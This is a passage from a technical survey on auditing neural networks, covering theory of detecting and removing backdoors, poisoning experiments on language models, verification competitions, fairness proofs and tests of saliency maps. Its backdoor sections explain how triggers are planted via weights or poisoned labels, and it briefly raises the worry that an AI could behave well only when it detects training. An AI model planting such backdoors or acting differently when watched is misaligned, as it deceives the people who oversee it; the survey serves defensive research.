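The defender has white-box access. The trigger has to be chosen at random, after the clean function is chosen. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has an oddity and "backdoor" it by moving the oddity elsewhere, and the defender could not tell which version came first.

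With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender can almost always win if ε is far below 1/d, but not otherwise. Suppose a class can produce every pattern on 1,000 inputs, and only those inputs ever occur. Changing one answer then gives another function in the class, with ε = 1/1,000, that looks no more suspicious than the original.

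When ε is much smaller, the defender can take a random batch of about 1/(5ε) inputs, label them with the suspect function, and use these labeled examples to predict the answer on the input in question. At least 80% of such batches contain no altered answer. The defender repeats this with new batches, takes the majority prediction, and rejects the input if that prediction differs from the function's answer. With d = 10 and ε = 1/100,000, the defender provably succeeds at least 99.8% of the time.

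The general prediction method takes exponential time. But if a class has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

Decision trees have an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A leaf at depth k, reached after k yes-or-no questions, receives 1/2ᵏ of the inputs. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more is therefore below one in a million. If a backdoored tree differs from the clean one on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the depths of the two leaves that the trigger reaches, one in each tree, must add up to at least 60. Otherwise the trees would disagree on more inputs than that. The clean tree's leaf is almost certainly shallower than 30, so the backdoored tree's leaf must be deeper. The defender can therefore run the tree once and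 reject the input if it lands at depth 30 or more.

This defence requires white-box access because it examines how the function reached its answer. No efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that two with the same behaviour look alike. ReLU networks can simulate such circuits, so the same limit applies to them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

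### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors that nobody can detect, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method comes from older work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program is meant to add and subtract numbers and keep only the last two digits, but it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs and the user doesn't know which. To compute 37 + 25 without asking the program for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 61. The program computes 37 + 61 = 98, then 25 − 61, which is −36 and counts as 64, and finally 98 + 64, which gives 62. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this enough times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely.

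The same trick works on a network if the true answers are close to a linear function. Suppose the network estimates house prices and the defender doesn't trust its estimate for one house. The defender chooses two random points on a straight line through that house's data. If the network's estimate is 140 at distance 2 and 160 at distance 3, extrapolating gives 100 at distance 0, which is the house itself. The points are chosen so that each, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, and an accurate network is usually right on such inputs. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the results.

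This needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. But extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic theorem, a network with 100 features must be within 50 cents of the linear function on most inputs to guarantee an estimate within 1,000 dollars. A refined version that uses some trusted data reduces this magnification. In the version for polynomials, errors are magnified much more as the degree rises.

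The defender can produce a whole clean model for yes-or-no functions that combine a limited number of parity patterns, each with substantial weight. A parity pattern records whether an even or odd number of certain features is present. Shallow decision trees are an example of such functions. Any sufficiently accurate network must contain the same main patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender queries the network to list the patterns and then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the attacker has no influence on the resulting model.

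All these methods need only black-box access, but they require two conditions. First, the network must be accurate on average, which the defender can test. Second, the true answers must have the right structure and the inputs must follow a suitable known distribution, which is uniform in these theorems. This second condition is demanding and usually has to be assumed. Nobody has shown that it holds for tumour scans or ordinary language. If the true answers have no structure, answers on other inputs give no information about the right answer for the input in question, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that black-box removal then takes at least as much work as training a new model.

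A more common technique, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the input and combines the network's answers. It queries the network only near the suspect input, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers throughout that neighbourhood.

### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

Many attackers can't choose a network's weights and can only add altered examples to its training data, which is called poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned examples can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature, which only its owner can produce.

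In the proof, V is the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels m examples according to V, and a publicly known training procedure turns them into a network that shows the planted behaviour on almost exactly the inputs that V selects. Anyone can then test whether an input is a trigger by running the network on it and checking for the behaviour. Training has therefore learned V from m examples, so a defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and expect an equally good copy. If the attacker's network misses 5% of triggers and shows the behaviour on 2% of other inputs, the defender can expect error rates of about that size.

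An efficient attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels. The theorem doesn't apply to the backdoors from 2022 and 2026, because there the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. The defender's copy is a neural network, so it can recognise triggers even if nobody can read the rule from it.

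Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender trained the same base model to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Both had the same number of labelled examples. Two of the five rules defining a trigger used lists of 16 numbers. One checked whether the number in a secret position was large, and the other used a secret weighted sum that wraps around at 1,024. The other three rules came from published attacks. The table gives accuracy on new inputs when there were 10,000 poisoned triggers, where 50% is chance. The first two rows show the range across models, and the rest show averages.

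| Trigger rule | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models fit the weighted-sum examples they had trained on with 82–87% accuracy, but this accuracy didn't generalize to new inputs. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows that ordinary training fails to learn the rule, but it doesn't show that every possible method would fail.

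The theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. Random inputs would almost never include the 64-bit pattern from earlier. Defenders might get examples from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. A developer who trained the network has the poisoned examples in the training data but still has to recognise them.

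Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. In these tests, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when there were one or two strings, and roughly three times as many when there were three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

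### Networks trained in the ordinary way

If secure digital signatures exist, a black-box examiner cannot rule out a backdoor in any kind of classifier. For most networks in use, the theorems don't establish whether a white-box examiner can rule one out. Standard ReLU networks don't meet the conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues, because ReLU doesn't preserve distances between negative values. Classifiers that narrow to ten outputs usually don't meet them either, and most networks also train their first layer. An earlier result covers some language models, but only if the backdoor-free versions already contain scrambled programs.

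No theorem guarantees that white-box examiners can find backdoors in ordinary networks, so the evidence on practical scanners and audits has to come from experiments.

Christiano and colleagues are also interested in flaws that nobody plants. They worry that an advanced AI system could learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and behave differently otherwise. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled circuits in their proof, but a trained network could still be hard to decipher in a looser sense. Their voting defence may not help here, because it relies on a randomly chosen trigger and on learning a new function, and learning is what produced the problem. Unlike the defender in their game, the developer has the training data and can record the whole training process. Whether that is enough to make defence feasible is an open question.

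## Benchmarks: what verification software can prove today

Software can prove facts about particular networks even though verification is NP-complete in general. The leading programs calculate a range that is certain to contain each unit's value, so they don't have to check every on/off pattern. If the output's range lies within what the specification allows, the proof is complete.

### Bounding a network's output

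The simplest way to calculate these ranges is interval bound propagation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1. The next layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, the program takes the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For the smallest value, it does the reverse. So y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2. If the output is y₁ + y₂, the same rule gives a range of −4 to 4.

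The true range is half as wide, because y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1, while y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1, so y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2 at once. Interval propagation keeps only the two ranges and ignores that both depend on the same inputs. Such errors tend to grow with every layer.

Linear bound propagation avoids the error by expressing each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels out. A ReLU needs extra treatment because its graph has a bend. If its input v lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the program encloses the graph between two straight lines:

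λv ≤ max(0, v) ≤ u(v − l) / (u − l)

Here λ can be any number from 0 to 1. For a range of −2 to 2, the upper line is v/2 + 1.

Suppose the example has two ReLUs before the output, so that z = max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂). Intervals give an upper bound of 4. The straight lines give z ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The actual maximum is 2.

### Splitting a problem into cases

Both methods fail to prove the specification that z never exceeds 2.5, although it is true. They are sound, meaning they never report a proof of something false, but incomplete, because they sometimes return "unknown". A complete method always reaches the right answer given enough time.

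The usual way to make a method complete is branch and bound. The program picks a ReLU, considers separately the case in which it is on and the case in which it is off, and recalculates the bounds for each. In the example, it could start with y₁:

- If y₁ is negative, the first ReLU gives 0, so z is at most 2 and this case is finished.
- If y₁ is zero or positive, the first ReLU gives y₁. The upper bound on z is still 3, so the program splits this case on y₂.
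  - If y₂ is also zero or positive, z = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If y₂ is negative, z = y₁, which is at most 2.

This proves the specification with three final cases instead of all four on/off patterns. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, one tight enough early bound can let the program skip an enormous number of patterns.

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps. The α stands for the slopes λ, which the program adjusts to make the bounds as tight as possible. The β stands for extra variables used to include each case's conditions, such as "y₁ is negative", when calculating the bounds. A graphics processor (GPU) can then calculate bounds for thousands of cases at once.

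Memory limits how large a network this approach can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights between 4,096 inputs and one layer of 262,144 units take up about 4 GB before the program stores any bounds. They tried two ways to split the work between two GPUs. One halved the peak memory, but its bounds were off by more than 700 in a deeper network. The other reduced peak memory by 34–39% and gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU.

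### From aircraft advisories to photographs

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues then used their program Reluplex to check 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Together the networks need less than 3 MB and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot test every possible distance and speed because these vary continuously.

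Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For 41 networks, it also proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those proofs took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four networks. It also found an input for which one network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the engineers planned to retrain that network. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the state of all the others.

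These networks are now an easy test for verification software. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 checks in a benchmark based on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

The benchmark is part of a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 checks. Each check consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and all verifiers run on rented computers of equal cost. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The table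 shows six of the 13 verifiers. Its last column also counts violations reported without a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Place | Checks settled | Wrong or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |

The winner settled 94% of the checks, but the people who propose the benchmarks choose the networks and specifications, so the figure doesn't estimate how many deployed networks anyone could verify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, still settled 46%.

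The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The benchmark has 18 specifications, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them. Each states that a particular photograph keeps its label when certain pixels change within set limits. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the original version left out changes to the whole image because of a problem with reading the files. In the 2026 version, the changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. The result is impressive for a network of this size, but the proofs cover only limited changes to a few photographs and don't establish anything about others.

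Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. Another benchmark uses two vision transformers, which process images with the same attention mechanism as language models. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The specification is that the answer must stay the same when colour values move up or down by as much as 1/255 of their range. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. The comparison with VGG-16 isn't entirely fair, because the transformer benchmark's designers left out images that simple methods could settle. But attention also multiplies computed values and uses exponentials, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to check, as the linear classifier with a million weights suggested.

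### The price of being provable

The VGG-16 benchmark covers only 18 specifications, whereas certified accuracy is measured over a whole test set. For one 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on each classifier for 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. The table's second column gives the largest change allowed to each colour value.

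| Images | Change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

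Ordinary training gives well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A buyer who wants proofs against changes of 8/255 would have to accept a classifier that misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered photographs, and would get a proof for only about a third of all the photographs.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on how often a network is both right and robust, because some of the images on which the verifier timed out may be safe. At 2/255, the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the normal network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be more robust even though the normal one has the better certified accuracy, and finding out would take a faster verifier or more time.

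High accuracy does not mean that a network will pass verification. A benchmark on German traffic signs includes two networks with more than 95% accuracy and one with 82%. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 checks, and no verifier proved the property in any of the other nine.

### Errors in the verifiers

Since a counterexample is much easier to confirm than a proof, the competition settles disagreements between verifiers by asking for the counterexample. An error may go unnoticed if every verifier wrongly reports a proof, or if only one verifier finishes. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer images, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false one. On other benchmarks, the judges counted ten of ACT's results as wrong or unsupported.

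Two benchmarks test for such errors with problems designed to have known answers. One consists of 100 logic formulas, half of them solvable, written as networks much like the 3-SAT construction described earlier. Four verifiers got all 100 right. The α,β-CROWN team designed the other benchmark, which includes counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that benchmark.

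The table lists 955 errors for a verifier called Agate, mostly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexample files. Such errors are easy to detect, but a false proof in a safety case could go unnoticed for years. Ladner and colleagues would like verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers store them with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. So 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Different processors add a layer's terms in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on two machines. Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic inside Reluplex, because exact arithmetic was too slow, and acknowledged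 that its soundness was therefore not guaranteed.

These rounding differences are tiny, but an attacker can look for inputs where they matter. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found adversarial images for networks that a complete verifier had declared robust. They also constructed networks for which a sound method gives wrong results because of rounding.

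Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in counterexamples, so one verifier could prove a specification while another "violated" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must be within the range, with no tolerance. An output that falls short of violating the specification by at most 0.0001 still earns the verifier its points, but it cannot overturn another verifier's proof. Some researchers check the program that runs the network instead of an idealised version of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for this, from single activation functions to whole networks, with known correct verdicts.

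### A verifier written by an AI

Vibecheck, which came second, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several known techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, and a fast GPU version of branch and bound that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck had or tied for the best score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of its gap to first place came from the traffic-sign benchmark.

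Bak's group also entered nnenum, an older verifier that won the competition in 2020 and came eleventh this time. The group's experience must have helped, and the public benchmarks from earlier years probably did too, because they let a coding agent test each new version on thousands of problems. Vibecheck also received no penalties, which is good evidence that it rarely makes mistakes on problems of this kind, though its proofs, like those of its competitors, depend on its code being correct.

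### Guarantees from random noise

Branch and bound is too slow for many image classifiers of practical size. Randomised smoothing is an alternative that runs a network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the answers, which for an image classifier means taking the most common one. It gives a statistical guarantee and needs only black-box access.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the image to change this answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the top answer with probability p, which must be above one half, the answer is safe within a distance of

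R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, where each colour value lies between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower bound on it from samples, typically 100,000 per image. Even if the network gives the same answer for every sample, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ. More noise increases this limit but also makes the images harder to recognise.

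Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the test images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for a distance of 0.5. Within that distance, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range, or change all 150,528 values equally, each by only a third of 1/255 of its range. The guarantee is weaker than it may first appear, but it applies to a full-sized classifier and requires no analysis of its weights.

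### Language models and proofs that use a mechanism

Text is harder to cover than images because it has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. One competition benchmark starts with sentences in which a user asks for medical advice or asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers reword each sentence, and a language model turns every version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires a small classifier with 128 hidden units to give the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing these lists. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 checks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence.

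*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating the language model itself into a simpler machine called a weighted automaton. This machine has a fixed number of states, reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplies numbers attached to the transitions between states. Established methods can compare such machines and prove properties of them. The translation records the model's outputs in a large table, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. If the table has a simple enough pattern, a small automaton can reproduce it.

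The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token beginnings, so the table would need more than 10²⁸ entries. The theory covers a transformer with one layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real transformer. The argument that attention can run as a step-by-step process also has a gap, because every step uses information from the last token before the process has reached it. Keeping a separate running total for each possible last token would fix this but take more memory. Duong and Nguyen, who develop the verifier NeuralSAT, and their co-author Le propose a different approach in *ZonoGPT* (2026). Its subtitle describes the work as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

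Knowing how a network works can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small one-layer transformers to find the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. With ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ lists, which makes this impractical.

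The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number with the most attention to the output. A proof can therefore check how much more attention each number gets than a smaller one, and whether the difference is large enough in the worst case. The number of combinations to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64³ = 262,144, and hardly depends on the length of the list.

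Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, but the drop was smaller when the proof relied on a more faithful account of how the network works. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the weights, which the account treats as noise. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction. These irregularities would probably be a much greater problem in a large language model, where researchers understand only parts of the mechanism.

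### Proving individual fairness

Individual fairness is easier to specify than the meaning of a sentence. To check it, a verifier compares two copies of the network that receive the same application except for the protected attribute. Plain intervals work badly here because they bound each copy's score separately. If each score can be anything from 0 to 10, the intervals allow a difference of up to 10, even when the copies always agree. Linear bounds can give a tighter limit on the difference by canceling what the two applications have in common.

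Suppose a lender's score is 0.6 × income + 0.4 × savings − 0.02 × a, where income and savings range from 0 to 1 and a is a protected attribute that is 0 or 1. The lender approves scores of at least 0.5. An applicant who scores 0.51 with a = 0 gets a loan, but an otherwise identical applicant with a = 1 does not. This pair shows that the model violates individual fairness, but if applicants are spread evenly over all incomes and savings, the attribute doesn't change the decision for 96.7% of them. A verifier can identify most of these applicants by dividing the possible combinations of income and savings into small regions and trying to prove, for each region, that changing a never changes the decision.

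*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) applies this idea to 25 networks for tasks such as assessing credit and predicting income. It divides the inputs into regions and, in each, removes the units that can never switch on. For every region it returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". The networks have between a couple of dozen and a few hundred units, far fewer than an image classifier, but a plausible number for a decision based on twenty answers in a form. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the percentage of possible individuals for whom the decision is provably fair. This is often more useful than a single verdict because it shows a lender whether the problem affects one applicant in a million or one in ten.

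None of the main competition's 30 benchmarks in 2026 concerns fairness, and its standard format could not describe a comparison between two runs of a network until that year. Proving fairness also gets harder when the proof must cover all inputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove a similar property, that close inputs always get similar outputs, only for small networks.

If a network fails the check, its developers can try to repair it. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that changes in training reduced its measure of unfairness by 65.4% on average, on census data and the data used to study COMPAS. AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, fell by less than 1%.

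The lender can also remove the score's direct dependence on a without a verifier, by calculating each applicant's score once with a = 0 and once with a = 1 and using the average. The average can still depend on a postcode or school that reveals nearly the same information, and a proof of individual fairness doesn't rule this out unless the specification covers it. Such a proof also doesn't establish group fairness, whose measures can conflict with each other.

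### Writing down what to prove

Someone has to supply the specification, and this is easiest when a network's inputs are physical quantities. Engineers can say what an aircraft should do at a given distance and speed, or which voltages a power grid can tolerate. Even then, the specification can be wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. The engineers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory.

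Nobody can write the specification for a tumour classifier, because it would have to define a tumour in terms of pixel values. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that people commonly regard networks as programs that emerge from data, without direct human guidance on how to do the computation.

Verifiers can check robustness as a substitute for correctness without a definition of a tumour. But a network that reports "no tumour" for every scan is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. Certified accuracy addresses this problem by also requiring the right label, but only for test images that someone has already labelled. The permitted changes can also be very small. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the best verifiers proved that 93 of 100 classifications stay the same when the camera moves or turns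 slightly, with movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach uses a second network in place of the missing definition. One benchmark uses an image generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, followed by a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The specification, that the two distances roughly agree, is easy to write down. Of 21 such checks, the best verifiers proved eight and found counterexamples to 12. A proof applies to the pictures the generator can draw, and only testing can show whether real camera images look like them.

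Much more can be proved about ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such work used to take experts years, and the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. One new result is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

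A memory error means the same thing in a video player as in a banking program, so one general definition works for thousands of libraries. A separate program checks each proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. AI labour may also make neural network verifiers faster, as Vibecheck suggests, but it won't by itself produce a definition of a tumour. A hospital could use a proof like Anthropic's to rule out memory errors in the program that runs its tumour classifier, but the proof wouldn't show whether the classifier detects tumours.

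## Controlled tests: whether explanation methods find known flaws

A hospital that can't prove its tumour classifier correct can still try to find out what the classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on a label that one clinic prints on its scans, it is flawed. Most tools for finding this out produce post hoc explanations, which don't require a definition of a tumour. But these explanations can be wrong, so researchers test the tools on networks whose flaws they already know.

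### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by its importance for the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for an answer changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and the rest stay the same. The gradient of a single weighted sum is its list of weights, but the gradient of a deep network varies from image to image because different images activate different ReLUs.

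Gradients can miss important pixels. Suppose the score is 1 − max(0, 1 − 5x), where x is the brightness of one pixel. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.2, then stays at 1. At x = 1 the gradient is 0, although the score would drop to 0 if the pixel were black. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the actual image, and multiplying the average by the difference between the two. Here the gradient is 5 for the first fifth of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1 and the method attributes the whole score to the pixel.

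Three other variants appear in the tests below. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients backwards through the network as usual, but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at a late layer, so it highlights coarse regions instead of single pixels.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME needs only black-box access. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model's output near that input. The weights are the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which tests LIME on US census data, uses 5,000 altered copies for each explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run can give different weights.

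SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Suppose a network estimates that an applicant with a job and savings has an 80% chance of repaying a loan, and its average estimate for all applicants is 50%. SHAP hides a feature by replacing it with values from other applicants and averaging the results. The network's average output is 60% with only the job known and 54% with only the savings known.

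The credit for the job depends on the order in which the program reveals the features. If the job comes first, it adds 60 − 50 = 10 points. If it comes second, it adds 80 − 54 = 26. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 18 points. Savings add 4 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 12. The two values add up to 30, the gap between this applicant's score and the average. With 12 features there are 4,096 combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

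Hiding features creates inputs unlike those in the model's training data, such as a photograph with grey squares or a record of a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how models can misclassify such inputs even when the relevant features remain, which makes the explanations unreliable.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP can also mislead people about the source of discrimination whenever a protected attribute has close proxies. Suppose a score is 1 for people in one postcode and 0 for people in another, half of the applicants live in each, and each postcode contains a single ethnic group. For an applicant who scores 1, SHAP divides the 0.5 by which the score exceeds the average between postcode and ethnicity. If it replaces hidden features independently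 of each other, postcode gets all 0.5 and ethnicity gets nothing. If it draws the hidden postcode only from people of the applicant's own ethnicity, each feature gets 0.25. Both calculations are correct, but a lender who saw only the first might conclude that ethnicity makes no difference, although the score separates the two groups perfectly.

### Why testers plant flaws

One way to judge a heat map is to compare it with an expert's marking of the relevant part of the image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applied this test to 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters, using five explanation methods on chest X-rays and pictures of pets. In most comparisons, maps from larger networks did not match the experts' marks any better. Some networks were accurate even though almost none of the highlighted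 area lay inside the marks.

That last result could mean that the map is wrong about what the network uses, or that the map is right and the network is using something other than the disease. Nobody can tell which from the map and the marks alone.

Testers plant a flaw in a network so that they know what a good explanation should show. They might add a small tag to every training X-ray of one class, train a network, and confirm that adding the tag to other X-rays changes its answer. They can also train a clean network on the same images without the tag, and check whether the explanation method reports a flaw that isn't there.

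### Scrambling the weights

An even simpler test removes everything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used classifier of photographs, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input. At each step they compared the heat maps with the originals. A map that depends on what the network learned should change.

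The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its map after many layers were random, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed that the map's positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost at once.

In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images with over 95% accuracy but does no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

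Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so the detector's output looks like a sensible explanation. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image have a related problem. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the network's weights are, and even random weights produce a map in the shape of the digit.

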